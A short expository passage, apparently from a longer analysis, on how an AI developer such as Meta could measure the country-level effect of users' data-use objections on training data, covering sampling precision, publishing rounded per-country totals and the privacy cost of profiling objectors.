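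The developer can limit this by assigning a country to each website instead of each person, keeping only the totals and deleting the individual labels. It can also examine a random sample. With 10,000 documents, it could estimate a country's share of 4.37% to within about 0.4 percentage points. That is enough to notice if a whole country is missing, but the developer would need about a million documents to detect the fall of 0.04 points that 220,000 erasure requests would have caused in the earlier German example. Small populations are even harder to measure, since a group with 0.05% of the documents would supply about five of the 10,000.

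Meta could publish the number of objections and the amount of social media text withheld for each country without collecting new information about users. It could round the figures for small countries such as Liechtenstein so that individuals cannot be identified.

Finding out how the objectors differ from other users is harder. Meta could compare their ages, interests and opinions with everyone else's, but it would have to profile people who had just asked it to use their data less. It could instead survey a random sample of users, though those who trust the company least would probably be the least likely to reply.
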